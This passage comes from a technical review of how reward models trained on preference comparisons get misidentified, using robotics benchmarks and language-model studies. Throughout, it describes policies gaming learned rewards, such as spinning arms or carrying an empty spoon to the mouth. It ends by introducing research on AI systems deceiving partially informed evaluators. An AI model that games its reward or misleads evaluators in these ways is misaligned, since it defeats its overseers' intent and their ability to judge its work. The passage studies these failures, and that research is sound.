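| Itch Scratching | 18.7 | 8.6 |

The policy also moved much further from the data in Reacher when the reward model's input included the distractors. Feeding was the exception, as it was for performance. In Itch Scratching, removing the distractors wasn't enough to produce a policy that could scratch, because the reward model was also poor at recognizing what counts as a scratch.

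Even in Reacher, the researchers could remove the distractors only because they knew the true reward. A developer who doesn't know it may still rule out some inputs by common sense, but would have to be careful. Joint speed, for example, is irrelevant in Reacher, but in Feeding the robot's speed affects the patient's comfort.

### Irrelevant inputs and misused ones

The errors differ in whether the true reward depends on the input and in whether the input rises as the robot gets closer to its goal.

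| Task | Input | Effect on true reward | Effect on learned reward | Rises with progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Angular velocity | None | Small bonus | No |
| Reacher | Torque | Penalty | Little or no penalty | No |
| Feeding | Spoon's offset from the mouth | Penalty on either side | Bonus for going further | Yes, up to the mouth |
| Itch Scratching | Tool's offset from the itch | Penalty on either side | Bonus for going further | Yes, up to the itch |
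| Itch Scratching | Movement of two joints | Penalty in either direction | Bonus in one direction | No |

Only the bonus for angular velocity is causal confusion in the narrow sense of relying on a distractor. Tien and colleagues describe the weights on the two joint movements as spurious, but they also list all actions as causal, because the true reward penalises large ones. Those inputs, like the offsets and the torque, are relevant to the reward, but the reward model used them wrongly. Removing every irrelevant input would therefore leave most of the errors that the maps revealed.

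The spoon's offset rises with progress, so a policy trained on a bonus for that offset has to bring the spoon towards the mouth before moving the spoon past it. This may be why the Feeding policy still succeeded in 60% of runs.

A policy can earn learned reward by spinning an arm or turning a joint without making any progress, so it can stop doing the task completely. The success rates of 10% in Reacher and 1.3% in Itch Scratching are consistent with this. But it is hard to be sure with only three tasks, and the Itch Scratching policy might have failed anyway because the reward model hadn't learned to recognize a scratch.

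### Two more tasks

Tien and colleagues also tested Lunar Lander, in which a small spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. Its true reward depends on a score for the lander's current state:

$$S=-100\,(\text{distance}+\text{speed}+|\text{angle}|)+10\,(\text{legs on the ground}).$$

The reward at each step is the change in $S$ since the previous step, minus a small penalty for firing an engine. These changes add up, so the total for a run depends on how much the lander's state improved from start to end and on the engine penalties.

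With 52,326 pairs, the reward model ranked 94.3% of test pairs correctly. The preference-trained policy earned an average true reward of −747, while the reference policy earned 179. But the learned reward was higher for the preference-trained policy (−1.4) than for the reference policy (−6.3), so it too was misidentified. Only one of the lander's nine inputs, its angular velocity, was a distractor, so the failure can evidently occur even when the inputs are few and almost all relevant.

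HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, was the exception. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was roughly right, and the problem was in policy training. The preference-trained policy succeeded in 33% of runs, compared with 86% for the reference policy.

This agrees with an earlier result. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned rewards from ranked runs of mediocre quality and trained policies on those rewards. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, the policies did significantly better than the runs, so the learned reward was still a good guide beyond the behaviour in the data.

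Tien and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, an input to the reward model. Faster is also always better, so a network that extrapolates linearly beyond the fastest run in its data will still be right. In Feeding, linear extrapolation gives the wrong answer as soon as the spoon passes the mouth. Whether a policy can safely leave the training data depends on whether the pattern the reward model found there still holds outside it.

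### How far do the results apply?

The experiments show that misidentification can happen under good conditions, but not how common it is. Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibited the problem because they wanted benchmarks for studying it. They also used small networks and a few dozen hand-chosen inputs, whereas many later reward models work from images or text. The main results used data from experts with added noise, which leaves out behaviour that neither an expert nor a random policy produces. When Tien and colleagues added runs from the trained policy, the reward was still misidentified.

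No person labelled any of the runs, and it is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. People make mistakes, whereas the simulated labels in the main experiments contained none. However, a person would immediately see that a spinning arm is bad if shown one, though the original data contained few or no such runs.

Later work has found a similar problem with human labels. Bakshi and Bose labeled their drawer task themselves by judging pairs of clips without knowing which was better. On the pairs they could decide, they agreed with the true ranking about 98% of the time. With 300 of these labels, the robot arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs when it searched only gently for actions with a high learned reward, and it failed in every run only when it searched harder. The robot used the learned reward to plan its actions, not to train a policy, so the experiment doesn't directly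 repeat Tien and colleagues' work, but it also combined accurate labels with a learned reward that failed when the robot searched harder.

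## Does more or different preference data prevent it?

More preference data of the same kind often fails to prevent reward misidentification, and in some experiments it made the policy worse. Different data can help, but only if some comparisons separate the misleading feature from the features that actually determine the preference. Whether a dataset contains such comparisons depends on the runs it includes, and wrong labels can hide this difference.

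### More comparisons from the same source

Tien and colleagues also trained reward models on smaller datasets. They compared every possible pair among 40, 120 and 324 runs, which gives 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4.0% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5.3% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10.0% |
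| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 5.7% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 43.7% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% |

In all nine cases, the preference-trained policy got a higher learned reward than the reference policy, so even the largest dataset left the reward misidentified. More data helped a lot in Feeding but made almost no difference to success in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the largest dataset gave the highest test accuracy and by far the worst true reward. This may be because the policy spins with as much torque as it can once the bonus for speed outweighs the penalty for distance, so a small change in one learned weight can cause a large drop in true reward. With only three seeds, a single extreme policy could also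 account for much of the drop.

The data grew less than the 67-fold rise in comparisons suggests, because the number of runs rose only eightfold. The labels amount to a ranking of the runs, and a ranking of 324 runs holds at most $\log_2(324!)$ bits of information, or about 2,240. Most of the 52,326 labels therefore follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, those two labels already imply that A beats C.

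Hwang and colleagues varied the amount of data in a harder setting, where no training comparison could separate the causal feature from a confound (a distractor that correlates with the labels). A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task's training data the larger cube was always the same colour. They then tested the reward model on pairs with the colours swapped.

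| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, picking up a cube | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy, placing a cube | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 76.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that extra samples merely reinforce the reliance on colour. That slightly overstates the problem, since both accuracies rose with ten times as much data, though by only 10 to 12 percentage points. Adding the labeller's stated reasons to the same comparisons helped more.

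### Why unlimited data may not be enough

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simple case of direct preference optimization (DPO) with unlimited data. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the model's score is a weighted sum of features, DPO is the same calculation as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model.

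Take one causal feature $c$ and one distractor $s$. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average amounts by which the preferred option exceeds the other on each feature. Let $\sigma_{cc}$ and $\sigma_{ss}$ be the average squared differences, and $\sigma_{cs}$ the average product of the two differences. As long as the gaps between scores are small, Moya and colleagues' equations give the distractor a weight of

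$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\dfrac{\sigma_{cs}}{\sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c}{\sigma_{ss}-\dfrac{\sigma_{cs}^2}{\sigma_{cc}}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Everything on the right is an average over the source of the data. Collecting more comparisons from that source measures these averages more precisely but doesn't change them.

Suppose that $\beta$ and both squared differences are 1 and the average product is 0.8. If the preferred option exceeds the other by 0.10 on both features, the distractor and the causal feature each get a weight of $2\times0.02/0.36$, or about 0.11, because these averages are the same for both.

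However, the distractor's weight is zero if the preferred option exceeds the other by only 0.08 on the distractor, which is exactly the excess expected from the distractor's correlation with the causal feature (0.8 × 0.10). Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is generally nonzero, but this exception is important because it covers a labeller who judges only by the causal feature and whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For such a labeller, any weight on the distractor is due to the finite sample, and more data will shrink it.

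The weight on the distractor persists when the distractor predicts the label better than the causal feature alone would explain. Data collection can cause this. If one language model writes all the preferred answers and a weaker one writes all the rejected answers, any consistent difference in style between the two identifies the preferred answer, regardless of the quality of the answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such features are more likely when the answers come from a few pairs of models than when they come from a large and varied pool.

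Moya and colleagues also tested a small neural network, to which their equations don't strictly apply. They scrambled the causal and distractor features together before giving them to the network, then tested it on pairs in which the usual correlation was reversed. According to their blog post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, accuracy on these pairs stayed at about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons.

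### Which comparisons separate a confound from a cause?

The example of the red and blue boxes shows which comparisons could correct such a model. The labeller wants the larger box. One reward model scores size and another scores redness.

| Boxes compared | Labeller's choice | Model that scores size | Model that scores redness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red, small blue | Large red | Correct | Correct |
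| Large red, small red | Large red | Correct | No difference |
| Large blue, small red | Large blue | Correct | Wrong |
| Large red, large blue | Either | No difference | Prefers red |

Comparisons between a large red box and a small blue one can't distinguish the two models, however many the developer collects. If both boxes are red, the model has to use size to predict the choice, but a weight on redness doesn't make its prediction worse. That weight does make the prediction worse in a comparison of a large blue box with a small red one. The same is true of a tie between two large boxes of different colours, if the developer includes the tie in the training data.

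The ordinary training method has no label for a tie, but a developer can enter the pair with the winner chosen at random, or enter it twice with opposite winners. If $m$ is the gap between the learned rewards of the two options, the average loss is

$$\ell(m)=-\tfrac12\left[\ln\sigma(m)+\ln\sigma(-m)\right],\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm}=\tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right),$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The loss is lowest when the gap is zero, so training pulls the two scores together. Since the options differ only in the distractor, the way to do this is to reduce the distractor's weight.

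The pull grows with the gap between the two scores, from 0.05 for a gap of 0.2 to 0.38 for a gap of 2, and a tie between options that already have equal scores has no effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model on ordinary comparisons, measured the gap it gave to each candidate tie and kept the ties with the largest gaps. In a linear model, 100 ties chosen this way improved accuracy under reversed correlations as much as about 300 random ones. They also found that a few ties make the model rely more on distractors, because the other weights shift in response.

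Adding ties to the training data also worked for a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant features such as the building's age and lobby size almost perfectly matched quality in the training data. Moya and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary comparisons chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels like those in training, but only 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties between hotels that differed greatly in the irrelevant features raised the reversed score to 87% and left the other at 92%. According to the blog post, ties without much difference in these features raised the reversed score only to 77%.

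Comparisons in which the better option scores lower on the confound correct the model more strongly per example than ties do, but a developer can construct such comparisons only for confounds that somebody has thought of. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* argues that the main advantage of ties is that they reduce the weight on any confound that differs between the two options, even if nobody has identified it.

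Using ties requires knowing that two options are equally good, which is difficult. One reader of the post objected that a fallible judge can tell only which answer looks good, and the researchers agreed that ties can't improve a model beyond the best judgement available. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided in advance which features mattered.

For a robot, both options in a comparison also have to exist as runs. In the feeding example, a useful tie would be between a spoon 2 units in front of the mouth and one 2 units behind it. The true reward is the same for both, but a reward model that scores the signed offset would put them 4 apart. Nobody can label this pair until a run has taken the spoon behind the patient's head.

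### Where the runs come from

Most of Tien and colleagues' runs came from an expert policy with random actions mixed in. To check whether this method caused the reward misidentification, they also collected runs from policies saved at different stages of training, as Brown, Goo and colleagues had done in 2019. In Reacher, the runs with random actions gave results as good as those from the saved policies, or slightly better. The similarity isn't surprising, because both methods start from a policy trained on the true reward, so they probably leave out much the same behaviour, such as fast spinning.

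Tien and colleagues also tried taking the missing runs from the policy that exploits the reward. They trained a reward model and a policy as before, then took 10 runs from the policy and labelled preferences between each new run and every other run, new or original. They added these comparisons to the dataset, trained the reward model and the policy a little further, and repeated the process for 50 rounds, adding 500 runs in total. Test error was very low, but true reward and success were still poor.

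This result is harder to interpret than the main experiments because several explanations fit the low test error and low true reward. The policy may have moved to a new error each time the labels corrected an old one. The new comparisons may have been too few, relative to the original ones, to change the network much. Or the policy may have needed more than the short extra training it got in each round. Fresh comparisons sometimes help, as in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment.

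Online collection may produce a poor reward model even when it produces a good policy. McKinney and colleagues tested for this by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent that gathers the data learns alongside the reward model, so at each stage the reward only has to guide it to improve on its current behaviour. A new agent starts with random behaviour, so the frozen reward has to guide it through every stage of learning.

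McKinney and colleagues ran the test in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. They always used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds, but the agent that gathered the clips practised for either 1 million or 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer practice produced better data-gathering agents, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards did worse.

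The mix of clips may explain this. An agent that practises for longer spends more of the collection period running well, so most clips in an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting had high true reward. The 1-million-step dataset covered the range from bad to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to tell good runs apart at the expense of telling bad runs from mediocre ones, which is what an agent needs when it starts learning. They didn't test this directly, for example by keeping the long practice and rebalancing the clips.

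These rewards also may not have been misidentified in the strict sense. A reward could rank good running above everything else and still give an untrained policy no useful direction, in which case the failure would be in policy training. Tien and colleagues' largest HalfCheetah dataset seems to have led to a failure of this kind. McKinney and colleagues' true returns show that the rewards were bad for training, but not whether they were misidentified or gave the policy no useful direction.

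In one environment, a 10-by-10 grid world where the agent had to reach one corner, longer practice did not significantly harm the new agents. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the data-gathering agent either finds the best policy for its current reward or explores so little that reward learning fails completely, which leaves little room for gradual decline.

### Averaging several reward models

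A developer can also reduce the damage from poor coverage without changing the data. In the grid world with two rooms, a single reward model sometimes overrated the unfamiliar outside room. McKinney and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised scores. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had gathered the data.

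Averaging works here because the errors on unfamiliar squares are largely random. Suppose the errors on the 200 squares of the outside half are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest will be about 2.7 on average, and a policy trained on the reward will head for that square. Averaging five independent models reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt5$, about 0.45, and the largest error to about 1.2. If that is less than the advantage of the inside room, the policy stays inside.

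An ensemble can't average away an error that all its members share. If every run keeps the spoon in front of the face, five networks trained on resamples of those runs will probably all learn that a larger offset is better. McKinney and colleagues used simple rewards in their experiments, and they caution that what helped there may not help at a larger scale.

### Choosing comparisons in Confusing Minigrid

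More data from the same source helps if the source occasionally produces a run that separates the true goal from the features that usually accompany it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six grid-world tasks in which such runs are scarce.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stands still. In a run that goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is as good a sign of success as the agent's position. A reward model that relies on calm water will reward an agent for stopping anywhere. One task has an otherwise empty grid. Another has obstacles that appear at random and sometimes make the agent wait away from the goal, which makes the confound easier to expose. The third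 has a row of lava with a gap in it.

Each of the other three tasks has a confound that holds in 90% of training environments and disappears in testing. In one, the goal beyond the lava is usually in the same place. In another, the door the agent has to reach is usually in the upper wall, and in the third, the key it has to pick up is usually yellow.

Chen and colleagues took their runs from an almost random policy, an intermediate one and an expert. They limited low-return runs to 10% of the dataset, because real-world failures are expensive and datasets tend to contain few of them. The limit also removes many of the runs that could show that calm water isn't the goal.

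Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), tries to get more out of each answer. It keeps a ranked list of runs and adds to it one at a time. To choose the next run $\xi$, it estimates how much the run's position $\psi$ in the list $T$ would reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights $\theta$:

$$I=H(\theta\mid T,\xi)-H(\theta\mid\psi,T,\xi),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This requires a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The algorithm then finds the run's place by asking the labeller to compare it with runs already on the list, and uses the network's own prediction to narrow the search. Runs of equal quality share a place.

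A run's place on the list determines how it compares with every other run there. The list has at most 30 places, so a search that halves it each time needs about five answers to place a run and can yield 29 or more labels.

Every method could use 300 answers in four of the tasks and 600 in Lava-Position and Go to Door. IMPEC used half of the 300 on random pairs and half on ranking. Of the 600, it used 200 on ranking. The table shows the true return of policies trained on each reward, with the standard deviation across five seeds. The p-value is the probability of an advantage at least this large for IMPEC if the two methods were equally good.

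| Task | Ordinary random comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had the higher average in all six tasks, but only the result for Lava-Position is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The standard deviations in the three water tasks are large because the ordinary method's reward model learned the real goal with some seeds, while with others it learned the confound and the method failed completely.

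Over 25 seeds, Chen and colleagues also counted 2 failures for IMPEC and 6 for the ordinary method (p = 0.08). Choosing runs for the ranked list at random led to 4 failures, and leaving out the automatically derived labels led to 3. Choosing informative pairs without building a ranked list led to 6, no better than choosing pairs at random. These differences are too small to show which part of the method matters most, although the ranking looks useful.

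When the researchers gave the ordinary method more data, it still failed with some seeds at 900 comparisons, but at 1,500 its results became as consistent as IMPEC's. IMPEC used 300 answers from the labeller, 150 for its initial random pairs and 150 for ranking, so the ordinary method needed five times as many. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data because they count only the random pairs.

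In these tasks, unlike in Hwang and colleagues' cubes, the confound sometimes fails in the training data. An agent following the almost random policy may stop far from the goal, and one environment in ten breaks the usual pattern. A larger sample contains more of these exceptions, and a flexible network can eventually learn from them.

### Wrong labels

Ranking can also spread a labeller's mistakes, because one wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place on the list, and every label derived from that place may then be wrong. Chen and colleagues kept errors rare in their experiments and list sensitivity to errors as a possible weakness.

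Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. A stochastic labeller chooses between two runs with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so most errors occur when the runs are almost equally good. A myopic labeller gives more weight to the end of a run than to its beginning. A skipping labeller gives no answer when neither run is good enough. A mistaken labeller reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability.

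Test accuracy stayed high with these labellers, but the policies got worse. In one set of results, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than one with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. Skipping is unusual among the four because it removes labels without making any wrong. It removes comparisons between bad runs, which McKinney and colleagues' new agents also seemed to lack.

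More data made results worse in some of the experiments with noisy labels. An October 2022 version of the paper attributed this to a growing share of wrong labels, because more runs meant more pairs that were hard to tell apart. The final version corrects this and reports a roughly constant share, 2.73% and 2.87% at the two dataset sizes. This is expected, since taking every pair from a larger sample of the same kind of runs increases the number of close pairs but not their proportion. A growing share of wrong labels therefore can't explain why more data did harm.

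The stochastic labeller is the most surprising case, since its errors follow the formula that the reward model assumes. With enough varied data, training should average them out. A likely problem is that these errors fall mainly on the comparisons that could reveal a small distractor weight. In the earlier arm example, the small speed bonus changed the order of two runs only if they were nearly equal in true reward. If the gap in total true reward is 0.1, a stochastic labeller picks the better run just 52.5% of the time, and each answer provides about 0.002 bits of information. If the gap is 5, the labeller is right 99.3% of the time, but a reward model with the bonus will usually get that comparison right too.

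Noise and distractors together did more damage than either alone. In Feeding, noisy labels raised the KL divergence between the preference data and the policy's behaviour from 4.7 to 13.2 when the inputs included distractors, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 when they didn't. By EPIC distance, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the preference data but further from it on the states the policy visited. In Reacher, noise raised the KL divergence with 7,140 comparisons (from 6.8 to 8.9) but lowered it with 52,326 (from 7.4 to 6.7). KL divergence therefore doesn't explain why the larger noisy dataset produced the worse policy there.

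## What if the reward model cannot see or compute what the labeller judged?

When a reward model lacks some of the information behind the labels, it relies on other inputs that predict what is missing. Those predictions hold for the behaviour in its training data but can fail once a policy trains on the learned reward. In one version of the feeding task, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs when the reward model received information about the food, and in 4% when it didn't. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model received nearly everything it needed but didn't learn to combine it, and the policy also failed.

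### How other inputs replace a hidden one

Suppose the true reward is $r=ax+bu$, where the reward model receives $x$ but not $u$. It also receives a distractor $z$. Measure all three from their averages, and write $u$ as its best linear prediction from $x$ and $z$ in the data, plus a remainder $e$:

$$u=cx+dz+e.$$

Because this is the best linear prediction, $e$ is uncorrelated with both $x$ and $z$. Substituting it into the true reward gives

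$$r=(a+bc)\,x+bd\,z+b\,e.$$

The reward model can't predict the last term from $x$ and $z$, so the weighted sum that fits best is

$$\hat r=(a+bc)\,x+bd\,z.$$

The causal feature $x$ gets an extra weight of $bc$, and the distractor gets a weight of $bd$ even though it has no effect on the true reward.

In an invented feeding example, $x$ is how close the spoon gets to the mouth, $u$ is how much food stays on the spoon, and $z$ is the angle of one joint. If $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=0.5$ and $d=0.25$, the learned weights are 2 on closeness and 0.5 on the joint angle.

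| Run | $x$ | $z$ | $u$ | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, keeps the food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gets closer, spills the food | 2 | 4 | −1 | 6 | 0 |

The learned reward is higher for the run that spills the food. It in effect uses the closeness and the joint angle to predict a food value of 2 for that run, when the real value is −1.

The numbers $c$ and $d$ are properties of the data and aren't fixed by the physics of the task. Reaching the mouth and keeping the food on the spoon are correlated in runs that mix expert and random actions, because an expert does both and random actions disrupt both. A policy trained on $\hat r$ gets the same reward for reaching the mouth with an empty spoon, so it has no incentive to keep the food on.

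A hidden input can let a distractor keep its weight even with unlimited data, because $c$ and $d$ don't shrink as the dataset grows. It can also reverse the sign of a causal feature's weight. If $c$ were −0.75, the weight on closeness would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the learned reward would penalise bringing the spoon to the mouth.

The result is exact for least squares, which fits a weighted sum to known reward values. It is only a guide to Bradley–Terry training, where $x$, $z$ and $u$ stand for differences between the two runs' totals and the remainder acts like extra noise in the labels. If the remainder's contribution to the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and independent of the inputs, Bradley–Terry training multiplies all the weights by roughly $1/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$. With $s=2$ that is 0.62, so the weights of 2 and 0.5 become about 1.25 and 0.31. This changes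 neither their ratio nor the policy that maximises the reward. A neural network can also predict $u$ with a curved function of the other inputs, which a weighted sum can't do.

A learner could instead estimate the hidden state explicitly and use the estimate as an input. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses the effect of errors in these estimates. Its simulations generate labels from the exact features, then fit a Bradley–Terry model using slightly wrong features. With enough data, the statistical error becomes small. The bound on the remaining error then depends mainly on how wrong the estimates are and on the bias from regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Better estimates would reduce the remaining error, but more labels alone would not.

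### Feeding without information about the food

Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for the Feeding task on labels that took the food into account, but they gave the model no information about the food. They compared three policies.

| Reward used to train the policy | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with all causal inputs | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned, without food information | −120.8 | 4.0% |
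| True reward, but the policy lacks food information | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The second policy brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food.

The third policy had no information about the food either, and it succeeded almost every time. The simulator counted the food when it calculated the reward, so a policy that tipped the spoon earned less and training moved it away from tipping. A robot can evidently feed someone without tracking the food, as long as its training reward does. The difficulty is therefore in learning the reward, not in acting without the missing information. (The third policy's scores are identical to those of the reference policy in the main experiments, so it is probably the same policy.)

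The result also means that the reward model could probably have computed a good reward. For example, it could have penalised the difference between the robot's action and the one the third policy would have taken. That penalty depends only on the action and the state without food information. But preference training fits a reward to the labels, and the labels don't favour one that happens to teach good feeding.

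The reward model also scores each step separately. Suppose the spoon tips early in a run and arrives at the mouth empty. The reward model's inputs at that point may be the same as for a full spoon, in which case the score must be the same too. The model could penalise the tipping when it happens, since its inputs include the spoon's orientation. But a label covers all 200 steps, so the model has to learn in training that the tipping was the reason for the label.

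The saliency maps broadly match the derivation. Without food information, the learned reward gave more weight to one joint angle, two components of the action and one component of the spoon's offset from the mouth. The joint angle corresponds to $z$ and the offset to $x$. A joint angle might predict spilled food because it affects the spoon's tilt, and certain actions might predict it because they jerk the arm, but Tien and colleagues didn't test either link.

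The match is weaker for the offset. Tien and colleagues found a similar weight on it in the reward model that did receive food information, so the missing food information can't be the only reason for that weight. The action components are also not pure distractors, since the true reward penalises large actions. One could test the explanation directly by predicting the food counts from the other inputs in the training data and comparing the resulting weights with those of the learned reward.

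Hiding the food made the learned reward generalise badly, and even on the preference data that reward was far from the true one as measured by EPIC distance. This is to be expected given the remainder $e$, which the visible inputs can't account for even in familiar runs.

### Why do two Feeding results disagree?

In the main experiments, the reward model for Feeding also had every causal input, but its policy succeeded in only 60.3% of runs and earned a true reward of −27.4. In the experiment on hidden inputs, the corresponding figures were 97.3% and 126.1. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

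Removing the distractors is probably not the reason. The code Tien and colleagues released for other tasks uses "full" for a set of inputs that includes the distractors. In Feeding, the reported KL divergence is 4.7 for both the fully informed reward and the reward with distractors.

The same value also appears in the paper's results for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, which is larger than the one in the main experiments. Tien and colleagues found that larger networks improved the Feeding policy when the dataset was large, so a difference in network size may explain the gap.

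Both success rates are far above 4%, so the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion that hiding the food greatly reduced success. But it does affect how much we can conclude from the main Feeding failure. If a different network was enough to raise success to 97%, then data of this kind don't always produce a policy that moves the spoon past the mouth. The saliency maps showed much the same weight on the offset in the successful case, so that weight alone doesn't determine whether the policy fails.

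### Learning what counts as a scratch

In Itch Scratching, the problem remained even though the reward model's inputs described the tool's movement and force. The robot gets credit for a scratch only when it meets three conditions at once: the tool touches the arm close enough to the itch, the point of contact is far enough from the previous one, and the force is not too high. As a formula,

$$\text{scratched}=\mathbf 1[\lVert p-p_{\text{itch}}\rVert<\rho]\;\times\;\mathbf 1[\lVert p-p_{\text{prev}}\rVert>\delta]\;\times\;\mathbf 1[f\le F_{\max}],$$

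where $p$ is the point of contact, $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous one, $f$ is the force, and each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The thresholds $\rho$, $\delta$ and $F_{\max}$ are fixed.

Adding comparisons, removing distractors and using larger networks each failed to produce a policy that could scratch. When Tien and colleagues gave the reward model a "scratched" indicator as an extra input, performance improved greatly.

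A simplified calculation shows how a reward model might go wrong without the indicator. Suppose that each of the three conditions holds half the time in the data, independently of the others. The weighted sum that best predicts a scratch is then

$$0.25\times(\text{number of conditions met})-0.25.$$

The reward per step is 0.5 when all three conditions hold, 0.25 when two hold and 0 when one does. A robot that rests the tool gently on the itch for all 200 steps meets two conditions and earns 50, although it never scratches. A robot that scratches during 60 steps and meets only one condition in the other 140 earns 30.

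The derivation from the start of the section applies here, with the scratch as $u$. The inputs contain the information, but a model that only adds them up has to replace the scratch with separate bonuses for its parts. A neural network could compute the scratch exactly with one ReLU unit, $\max(0,\text{number of conditions met}-2)$. However, it first has to work out each condition from raw coordinates and forces, guided only by which of two 200-step runs was better. With the indicator as an input, the network needs only a single weight.

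Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learns simple correlations that involve a few inputs and hold throughout a run. They suspect these correlations keep it from learning a relation in which many inputs matter, each only in certain contexts. The saliency map fits this explanation, because the gradient for each input stayed roughly constant during the run. The gradient for moving the tool should instead be large when the tool is touching the itch and small when it is elsewhere.

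The network may fail to learn the complex pattern because it learns a simple correlation first. If that correlation already lets it predict more than 90% of the labels with confidence, few comparisons remain to push it towards the complex pattern. But the map comes from a finished network, so it can't show what the network learned first. Real scratches may also have been too rare in the data, or too closely tied to being near the itch, for the network to learn the difference from the labels.

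The inputs may also have been slightly incomplete. They include the tool's position one step earlier, but the rule uses the previous point of contact. If the tool lifts off the arm and comes down again, its position one step earlier doesn't show where it last touched. The indicator would supply this missing information as well as removing a calculation from the network's task.

The paper reports the same KL divergence, 8.6, for the reward with the indicator and the reward without distractors. Both figures may therefore describe a single reward model that had the indicator and no distractors. If so, the indicator could be part of the reason the paper reports a smaller shift after removing distractors.

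One could distinguish between these explanations by training a network to predict scratches directly from the same inputs, with a correct label at every step. If it succeeded, the inputs would contain the needed information, and the preference labels would be the problem. If it failed even with a large network and plenty of data, the inputs would probably lack that information.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in language models. To judge a solution to a maths problem, a reward model must determine whether the answer is correct, which may take a calculation as long as the solution. The paper argues that Bradley–Terry reward models have difficulty learning this and rely on how detailed the solution is. The full solution is in the input, as the tool's movements are in Itch Scratching, but correctness is much harder to compute than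 length or detail.

### When the labeller lacks the information

In the Feeding experiment, the labels were correct and the reward model lacked the information behind them. "Partial observability" can also mean that the labeller lacks information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this second problem. They assume that an evaluator who sees only part of a run forms a belief about the rest and judges the run by its expected return under that belief. If what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, then unlimited comparisons teach the reward model

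$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid \vec o)\,G(\vec s'),$$

where $\vec s$ is the actual run, $\vec o$ is what the evaluator sees of it, $B$ is the evaluator's belief about which run took place, and $G$ is the true return.

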